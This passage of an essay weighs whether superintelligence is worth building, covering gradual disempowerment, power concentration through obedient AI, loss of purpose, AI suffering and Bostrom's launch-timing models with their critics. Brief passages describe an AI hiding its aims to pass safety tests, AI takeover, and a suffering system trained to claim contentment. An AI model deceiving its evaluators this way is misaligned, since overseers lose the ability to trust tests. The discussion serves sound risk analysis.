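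The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on oil or other natural wealth instead of its citizens' taxes. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend a good deal of their oil money on jobs and services for citizens, so *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to list them with Venezuela among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. But Saudis have no way to vote their rulers out, which makes their country a good example of relative disempowerment.

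Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. So the comparison with oil states gives the argument only limited support. It isn't very comforting either, because every oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, and a heavily automated state might not.

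Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that hardly anyone in this story fights back. The story includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. People who expected to lose their jobs and influence might organise against AI long before it could replace them, and the conflict could be severe. He is probably right about that. But strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers, so people would have to win before AI could replace them.

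*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on machines is not enough to meet this definition, since people already depend on electricity grids and can still change who runs them.

### Power for whoever gives the orders

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed within three days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the building where the Russian parliament was holding out. Machines that always obeyed would have stormed it. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of people might use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else. Obedience protects people against a takeover by machines, but it also removes one of the main obstacles to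 a takeover by other people, which is that those ordered to carry it out may refuse.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into political power, so that other people's interests count for less and less. They would not have to stage a coup. Railway and oil magnates did something similar in the nineteenth century, but they needed workers, and those workers could strike. A government that answered to voters also eventually broke up Standard Oil.

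Power could also concentrate in one country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could place itself above all other states, where no authority stands now. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, or stop all of its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead fairly quickly. If they are right, several strong states might survive, but each could still use obedient machines to rule its own people.

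Kulveit and colleagues expect that even politicians could lose real influence. That is harder to believe if AI systems are obedient, since a president who noticed the loss could order them to change course. But the president might not dare to if a rival country was gaining an advantage by leaving more decisions to its own AI systems.

### Nothing left to do or decide

Even if machines provided everything people wanted, people might lose their reasons for making an effort as well as their influence. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem and nobody misuses it. People no longer need to work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. He is more troubled by deep redundancy, in which effort loses its point outside work too. Nobody would need to exercise to stay healthy if a drug worked equally well, or to study if a machine could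 put knowledge straight into the brain. A robot might even raise children better than their parents could.

When engines replaced muscles, people turned to work that needed brains. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what role brains will have once machines replace them too. Bostrom is fairly hopeful. He thinks people could still enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake, keep up traditions that only humans can keep up, and set themselves goals that rule out help from machines. Chess offers some support for this, since people still play enthusiastically even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess was always a game, and a hobby might not replace what a surgeon would lose if she learned that patients did better without her.

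The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what matters most about being human. Someone who visits a sick friend isn't trying to be the best available visitor, so the visit would still have a point even if a better visitor existed. Friendship and love might therefore survive deep redundancy better than medicine or engineering.

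John Danaher, another philosopher, would welcome the end of most paid work, but his *Automation and Utopia* (2019) warns that machines could cut the connection between what people do and the good things that happen. If AI cured cancer while human researchers only watched, the cure would not be their achievement. His earlier *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that citizens can reasonably object to government decisions they can't understand or take part in, even if the decisions turn out well.

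Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Each politician would be choosing sensibly, and the advice might be excellent. But after a few decades, even if elections continued, there might be nobody left who knew enough to disagree with the advice.

### Harm to the machines

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence might not be conscious, while the philosopher Thomas Metzinger fears that an AI might be. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Governments could lift the ban earlier or extend it, depending on what researchers learned.

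On Metzinger's account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, and can enter states it experiences as bad. It must also be unable to recognise those states as mere representations, so that the pain seems real and its own. Developers can copy software easily, so one mistake could produce suffering in millions of systems. Obedience would not prevent this and might hide it, since developers could train a suffering system to say that it was content.

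Nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious, and some philosophers think consciousness requires a living body. This uncertainty makes the moratorium hard to apply. If companies that train large AI models don't count as knowingly risking consciousness, the moratorium would miss the most likely source of artificial consciousness. If they do, Metzinger is in effect asking for a ban on advanced AI.

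### The case that it depends on how people build and govern AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed and depends heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well its developers test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI could also help defend people against AI that others built carelessly. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is worth the risk without saying how people will build it.

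One careful company can't do much alone. Suppose that ten companies each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster would be:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

If one of the ten companies cut its own risk to 1 per cent, the total would fall only to about 38 per cent. If all ten did so, it would fall to about 10 per cent. The figures are made up, but they help explain why Amodei puts so much effort into influencing competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

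The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because even people's best work can reduce a risk and still leave it high. Amodei also has a strong interest in the answer, since Anthropic's strategy makes little sense if careful work can't make AI safe. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that careful work couldn't.

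Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, except for their economic and social effects. That exception matters a lot to anyone worried about obedient AI. Amodei's examples are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which developers can do a great deal about, but they have much less influence over whether governments continue to need taxpayers.

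Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If the value of AI depends on how well societies govern it, an AI that did as it was told could still do harm if they governed it slowly and badly, even if they were capable of governing it better.

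The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, have more confidence in institutions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as normal technology. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide whether to use them, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

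Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A hospital can decline to use a system, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and a regulator can forbid it. A system could not remove these limits just by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect problems such as inequality, and they admit that social effects are hard to foresee. AI companions and "AI psychosis", for instance, took most observers by surprise. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to react quickly to harms that nobody predicted. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Basis Point Insight's summary of their argument, they consider concentrated power and the erosion of democracy much more plausible than a disaster caused by superintelligence.

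*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Slow adoption does not refute Kulveit and colleagues either, since they also describe a gradual process. It would mainly give people more time to respond. The main disagreement is about whether people will keep the job of controlling AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or companies that employ human controllers will lose to companies that don't.

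People might keep control of AI through rules like those in aviation. Autopilots do most of the flying on long journeys, but regulators still require two pilots on large airliners. No airline loses business by obeying, because the rule binds its competitors too. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the pressure to drop such rules grows as machines improve and human controllers add less.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they don't try to predict what will follow the world they describe. Someone who expects superintelligence could accept almost everything they say about the next few decades and still worry about what comes afterwards.

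### Do tools have politics?

Philosophers have long argued about whether technology is neutral. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, Joseph Pitt (2014) argues that objects contain no values, while people have values that guide what they make and how they use it. Langdon Winner took the other side in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is the bridges over the roads to a Long Island beach, which the official Robert Moses supposedly built low to keep out buses, and so the poor and black people who relied on them. Historians have since disputed the story, but even if it is true, Pitt would attribute the prejudice to Moses rather than to the bridges.

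Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer to AI. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine so expensive that only large farms could make good use of it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody had plotted to ruin the small growers. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The tomato growers as a group had that choice, but a single grower who declined to use the harvester might well have lost the farm.

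Winner also made a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of politics. A country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control them, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. The harvester did not require any particular politics, since the state could have paid for a smaller machine or helped small growers to share a large one.

AI is an awkward case for Pitt because developers deliberately train systems to favour some actions and refuse others, though he could still say that the values belong to the developers. But deciding whether AI is harmful in itself doesn't require settling where the values are. The harvester did its damage under one set of institutions and might have done little under another, whereas the bomb needs a chain of command under any institutions. A harm belongs to AI itself only if, like that chain of command, it would appear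 under any institutions people could realistically set up.

### Which of the harms could better institutions remove?

Concentration of power differs from the chain of command because nothing about a capable machine determines how many people give it orders. A constitution could divide control of the most powerful systems among a president, a legislature and the courts. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as the KGB men refused theirs, but someone would still have to decide which orders were illegal, and that person would have a lot of power.

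Safety measures against one danger can also make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers call for tighter control of AI and others for wider distribution. Allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the strongest models would keep those models from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power. Better institutions could probably prevent a tyranny if people set them up before anyone was able to impose one.

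Gradual disempowerment is harder to prevent, because it would weaken the institutions that people would use against it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents legally accountable, says the remedies will be political, since humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. They will, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will have much influence once a government no longer needs its voters. The paper on token taxes recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The money would help, but if the government then paid everyone an income, people would become more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less.

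Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates to argue for each person's interests. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that obeyed strict rules could fall behind one that didn't. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on competition as well as capability. If every country accepted the same limits and could check that the others were keeping to them, none would have to choose between protecting its citizens and keeping up with its rivals. But an authority strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere would concentrate a great deal of power. Advanced AI is therefore not certain to cause gradual disempowerment, but it may be likely to unless states cooperate much better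 than they do now.

Whether institutions could prevent machines from suffering depends on whether great intelligence requires the capacity to suffer, which nobody knows. If great intelligence doesn't require consciousness, developers could build systems that feel nothing, once researchers had learned to tell which systems are conscious. If it does, developers might still be able to leave out the capacity for bad experiences. The harm would follow from the capability alone only if suffering were inseparable from intelligence, and avoiding it would then mean not building such machines.

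Institutions could do quite a lot to protect self-government. A country could reserve certain decisions for citizens even if a machine would make them better, just as people let adults choose their own careers and spouses without asking who would choose best. Institutions could do much less to preserve purpose. A government could ban machines from medicine so that patients still needed human doctors, but some patients would then die so that doctors could have a purpose, and the doctors would know it. No law can make someone's work necessary when a machine can do it better. Of the four harms, the loss of purpose follows most directly from what the technology can do, though people in dull or dangerous jobs might not consider it a harm.

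## The view that forgoing it would be the greater harm

Forgoing superintelligence would also do harm. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and illness, and superintelligence might find cures. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that everyone now alive will die without it too, and asks how much risk of extinction they should accept for the chance of being cured.

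### Russian roulette or surgery?

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might help, if the patient survives the wait. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one Roman Yampolskiy and the writer Tam Hunt have made with Russian roulette, where a person would be safe if they didn't play.

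The comparison with surgery corrects the mistake of assuming that a future without superintelligence would be safe. It is less accurate about who takes the risk. A failed operation kills one patient, who agreed to it, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who opposed it and children too young to have an opinion, and prevent future generations from being born.

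Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations by adopting the person-affecting view. Most earlier models of this trade-off, including one by the economist Charles Jones, took the impersonal view. Bostrom also leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds matter morally. When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected to the person-affecting view, he replied that he was not claiming it was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered, but that he thought it might form part of a more plausible view and so was worth working out.

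### The go/no-go model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent. A person whose risk never rose above that could expect to live for about 1,400 more years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

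(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent, because the life people could gain is 35 times as long as the life they would be risking.

The general version also allows for life getting better or worse:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because it cured some diseases but not ageing, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to about 67 per cent.

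Even a 33 per cent chance of extinction is far more than most people would knowingly accept. In his working paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version he calls this "plausible", which fits a result that depends on so many assumptions better.

### How long should we wait?

Nobody actually has to choose between now and never. If researchers are making AI safer, a later launch would be less dangerous, but more people would die before it happened. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. The launch date that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is then:

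*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

The symbols mean:

- *t*\* is the best number of years to wait.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the same yearly death rates as before, 0.025 without superintelligence and about 0.0007 after a successful launch.
- *r* is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If it removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so progress of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105.
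- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose that safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best wait is about 0.7 years, or eight months. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best wait is about 9.4 years. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 18.6 per cent, because rearranging the formula gives:

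risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The starting risk does not appear in this equation, so it does not change the level of risk that people should finally accept. A higher starting risk means a longer wait to reach that level.

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how risky the launch is. If the risk is 50 per cent, waiting a year cuts it to 45 per cent but gives each person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. Their chance of surviving to enjoy the long life still rises, from 50 per cent to about 54. If the risk is 10 per cent, waiting a year cuts it only to 9, and their chance falls slightly, from 90 per cent to about 89. The break-even point lies somewhere between those two risks.

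Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers halved the risk every year, a starting risk of 50 per cent would call for a wait of only 3.9 years, because they would soon have done most of the work. If they removed just 1 per cent of it a year, waiting would achieve so little that it would be best to launch at once. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. (For a risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years. A LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a slip, and the formula does give 31.4.)

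The formula probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but most people die late in life. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Using 0.76 per cent for *m*₀ lowers the risk at launch from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. The best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent then grows from eight months to about eleven years. In practice it would be somewhat shorter, though still years, because today's population would die faster as it aged.

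### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The waits below come from his tables. "Progress" is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait | 14.3 years |
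| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait | 27.1 years |
| People also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. An expected 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the go/no-go model from 97 per cent to about 44. The 97 per cent figure, the most quoted number in the paper, therefore applies only to people who value a year in the thirty-fifth century as much as next year, which most people probably don't.

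If superintelligence made life better as well as longer, people would have more reason to hurry. Bostrom found that this effect levels off. Once life after launch is good enough, the years before it hardly matter compared with the chance of reaching it, so making that life 10,000 times better would not move the best launch date much further. A large improvement can also reverse the effect of discounting, making it favor an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life to begin.

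Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of *x* years of life (discounted and adjusted for quality) is:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The larger γ is, the less value each extra year adds. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with that value would take the bet only if the chance of doubling their years was at least 60 per cent. He concludes that even substantial caution doesn't radically change the results, and the table supports this when safety progress is fast. But a γ of 0.26 represents quite mild caution, and it comes from research on ordinary lifespans. People might be much more cautious about a bet involving everyone they know.

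### A pause once AGI exists

Researchers can't yet test the system that will matter most because nobody has built it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study a finished AGI and use it to help them, then slow down as the easy problems run out. In a typical scenario, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent after that. The model still includes discounting, a better quality of life and caution about risk.

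If AGI existed today and launching it carried a 50 per cent risk, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 26 per cent. The best pause would be 3.6 months if the risk began at 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it began at 80 per cent or more. These pause lengths recur throughout the table because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points. The model therefore offers little independent evidence that a short pause is best. It shows that people should launch once further delay does little to reduce the risk, but the length of the pause depends on a guess about when that will be.

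The same assumption can justify hurrying towards AGI. Suppose that AGI would normally take five years to build, that safety work would remove 5 per cent of the risk in each of those years, and that the risk today is 50 per cent. According to this model, someone who could have AGI immediately should take it and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would come five years earlier, but with a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A company could hurry to build AGI and then find that competition prevented it from pausing. Bostrom says that one developer has little scope to pause while its lead is only a few months.

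He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a test each time they reduce it by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction passes four times out of five. These tests do not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they can expose a very dangerous system. The best policy is to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad.

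Testing made people better off in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, though sometimes only slightly. In one, it delayed the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5.1 and cut the average risk from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In another, it brought the launch forward by about two years and raised the risk a little. But a system hiding its aims would try to pass the tests, and a more capable system would be more likely to succeed. Testing could therefore encourage people to launch the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

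### Who gains from an early launch?

A healthy 25-year-old can wait twenty years for a safer launch of advanced AI, but an 85-year-old would probably die first. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and may not get another chance. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as philosophers called prioritarians recommend, the best date for society as a whole is also earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

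One reply is that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so extra centuries would be worth little. This view would favour the young and justify a much longer wait. Bostrom thinks that people who find it attractive are picturing the pain and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Old people evidently value their lives more than others assume. This is a good reason not to decide for them that they wouldn't want another thousand years, though it isn't quite evidence that they would.

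### Does the argument endorse killing most people?

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk of extinction can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. One LessWrong reader inferred from this that if a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is worth taking, then so is a launch that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find such a launch monstrous, yet it seems better than Bostrom's gamble in at least one way, since the survivors could have children and humanity would continue.

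Bostrom replied that he didn't mean the go/no-go model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, although his paper lists that limit under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". He said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that he built the later models because this one leaves so much out. He added that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. Killing at random would also be extremely unequal, and some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

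The distinction between killing people and exposing them to a risk is important, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, which is also that the timing formula accepts large risks. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes 5 per cent of it a year, the formula puts the best launch date at the point when the risk has fallen to about 32 per cent, although waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero. The objection shows that average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters, which Bostrom accepts, but it doesn't show that life expectancy is unimportant.

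### People care about their descendants

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the models count only how long and how well people live. People also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. A person-affecting view could give weight to these wishes, because they belong to people alive now.

Bostrom answers that older and younger relatives care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he might want an earlier one for hers, so their preferences roughly cancel out. He says that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he puts off. His first answer is reasonable for relatives who are all alive, but it doesn't work for descendants not yet born, because they have no parents or grandparents to save by hurrying and they lose everything if the launch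 fails.

Another reader calculated how even modest concern for future generations would change the timing. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, people willing to sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6. The same change delayed every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, including those that had been immediate. So the case for haste depends on people caring almost entirely about those already alive.

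If the best time to launch under the model is three years away today, it will be two years away next year, because the risk will have fallen by then. One participant mistakenly suggested that the wait would still be three years, so the launch would never come. Bostrom does think that people could put off the launch forever for psychological reasons, like a swimmer who always intends to get into the cold water in another minute.

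### The 1,400 years are an assumption

Several readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and Bostrom could have chosen a million or a billion. He agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. He added that under his fuller models, an immediate launch would not always be best, even if people could live for a billion years.

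He is right about that, even for the basic formula. With progress of 10 per cent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the risk at launch only from 18.6 per cent to about 19.2. A shorter life makes much more difference. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would be nearly 20 years. The argument holds even if people live for less than 1,400 years, but only if superintelligence does far more than cure a few diseases.

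The argument also depends on most people receiving the treatment. One reader asked what would happen if only billionaires did. If 1 per cent of people lived for another 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be about 54 years, and the limit in the go/no-go model would fall from 97 per cent to about 25. The other 99 per cent would have shared the risk without living any longer. Medicines usually become cheaper with time, so this case is pessimistic, but it is a real possibility if AI concentrates power as much as some people fear.

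Bostrom's models also include no outcome worse than everyone dying and having no remaining years, and this omission could matter more. One reader argued that an AI obedient to a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A very long life under such a tyranny could be worse than death. Yet it would count as a success in the models if the tyrant provided good medicine, unless the quality of life after the launch were set very low.

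### Häggström: nobody has asked the patient

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom influenced his thinking about AI as much as almost anyone, so Bostrom's paper shocked him. He objects that it considers only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the enormous number who might live in the future. Bostrom says openly that he leaves future people out, but Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say they merely follow from a view he doesn't hold.

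This seems a little unfair. Philosophers often work out what a view implies without accepting it, and Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that his own papers on existential risk had done the same for the impersonal view. Häggström has a stronger point when he holds Bostrom responsible for which analysis he published first. If superintelligence may arrive soon, a paper about why humanity should hurry could influence people before the paper about future generations exists. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it supports no particular policy by itself, but it also offers a slogan that is much easier to remember than that caveat. The economics blog Marginal Revolution at least quoted the person-affecting condition along with the slogan in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

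Häggström also thinks that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with their well-being. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and would think it mad to ask. He is especially troubled that in some of Bostrom's tables, launching immediately is the best choice even at a 95 per cent risk. Bostrom gets that result only when he assumes that safety work makes no progress and that people do not discount the future. But even his milder results would support taking risks that most people might refuse.

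Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can decline an operation. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks builders of superintelligence should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and someone can still work out the odds to help them make it.

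That defends the calculation, but it doesn't give any company permission to act on it. Consent also raises a difficulty for Häggström, because if the healthy majority voted to wait thirty years, many old and ill people who might have preferred to take the risk would die. They would have a serious grievance, though a weaker one than people killed by a launch they had voted against. Everyone dies eventually unless somebody invents a cure, and failing to provide one is different from exposing people to a new danger without their consent. Häggström therefore gives a good reason not to let a few executives decide whether to launch, but he doesn't show that the decision should be no.

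### Could narrower AI do the same good?

Bostrom compares superintelligence with a future in which medicine improves little. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes a third option in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that people should forgo AGI and superintelligence and build AI tools instead. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, the ability to do almost any kind of task, and the ability to act without supervision. A system with only one or two of these qualities could still be extremely useful, and people could keep control of it. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any human can, but it can't set its own goals or take over a company.

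If tools like that could deliver much of the benefit, the surgery comparison would change, because the patient could instead take a drug that was less dramatic than the operation and much less likely to kill. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly called the choice between superintelligence and stagnation a false one. Narrower AI might also help people reason and cooperate better, making them less likely to take a foolish gamble later.

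Bostrom accepts that better medicine would change his results. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today would survive that long. His timing formula also favours a longer wait if narrower AI gave people 200 more years on average instead of 40. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch would then be when the risk had fallen to about 4 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that would take about 24 years, rather than nine. Someone who cared only about living as long as possible would still want superintelligence eventually, because it would offer 1,400 years rather than 200.

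The main reply is that such a breakthrough probably won't come quickly. Bostrom expects new treatments to spend years in clinical trials, and then more years reaching people around the world. He thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, by making weapons or wars more dangerous. On LessWrong, he said progress against ageing had been slow so far, but AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the available tools would be at their best.

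But clinical trials would slow down a superintelligence's treatments too. It might design better drugs and make fewer mistakes, but doctors would still have to find out whether an anti-ageing treatment stayed safe over many years. The models leave out this delay and have the death rate fall on the day of the launch. They should treat the two kinds of AI alike. Bostrom also doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is without superintelligence. One critic found this strange in a paper that divides safety research into four phases. It is a serious gap, because Bostrom says the answer could change the best launch date by decades.

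Narrower AI might also not be enough for problems such as ageing. AlphaFold solved a well-defined problem with a large set of known answers to learn from, whereas ageing involves many processes, and researchers don't agree on which matter most. Progress might require a system that can draw on all of biology, propose its own experiments and learn from the results. That system would have most of the generality and independence that Aguirre wants to avoid. Nobody knows how general and independent a system can be before it becomes dangerous, and companies would have a strong incentive to set the limit as high as they could.

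Bostrom also points out that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill a large share of the people alive today, and he hopes superintelligence would help prevent both. Narrower tools might help too, by detecting new viruses early or speeding up vaccine development, but they couldn't make governments trust each other. Bostrom says that if people somehow became safe from disease and from one another, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to superintelligence.

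## The view that it will be built whatever its value

Bostrom's comparison with surgery assumes that somebody decides whether to operate. Many people doubt that anybody can make that decision about superintelligence. They think someone will build it whether or not it is good for the world, so a government or company can at most affect when it arrives and who builds it. Some who hold this view are cheerful about it, while others expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

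They give four main arguments, which support different claims: that superintelligence will exist eventually, that it will exist soon, or only that no single actor can stop it.

### Anything possible will be invented eventually

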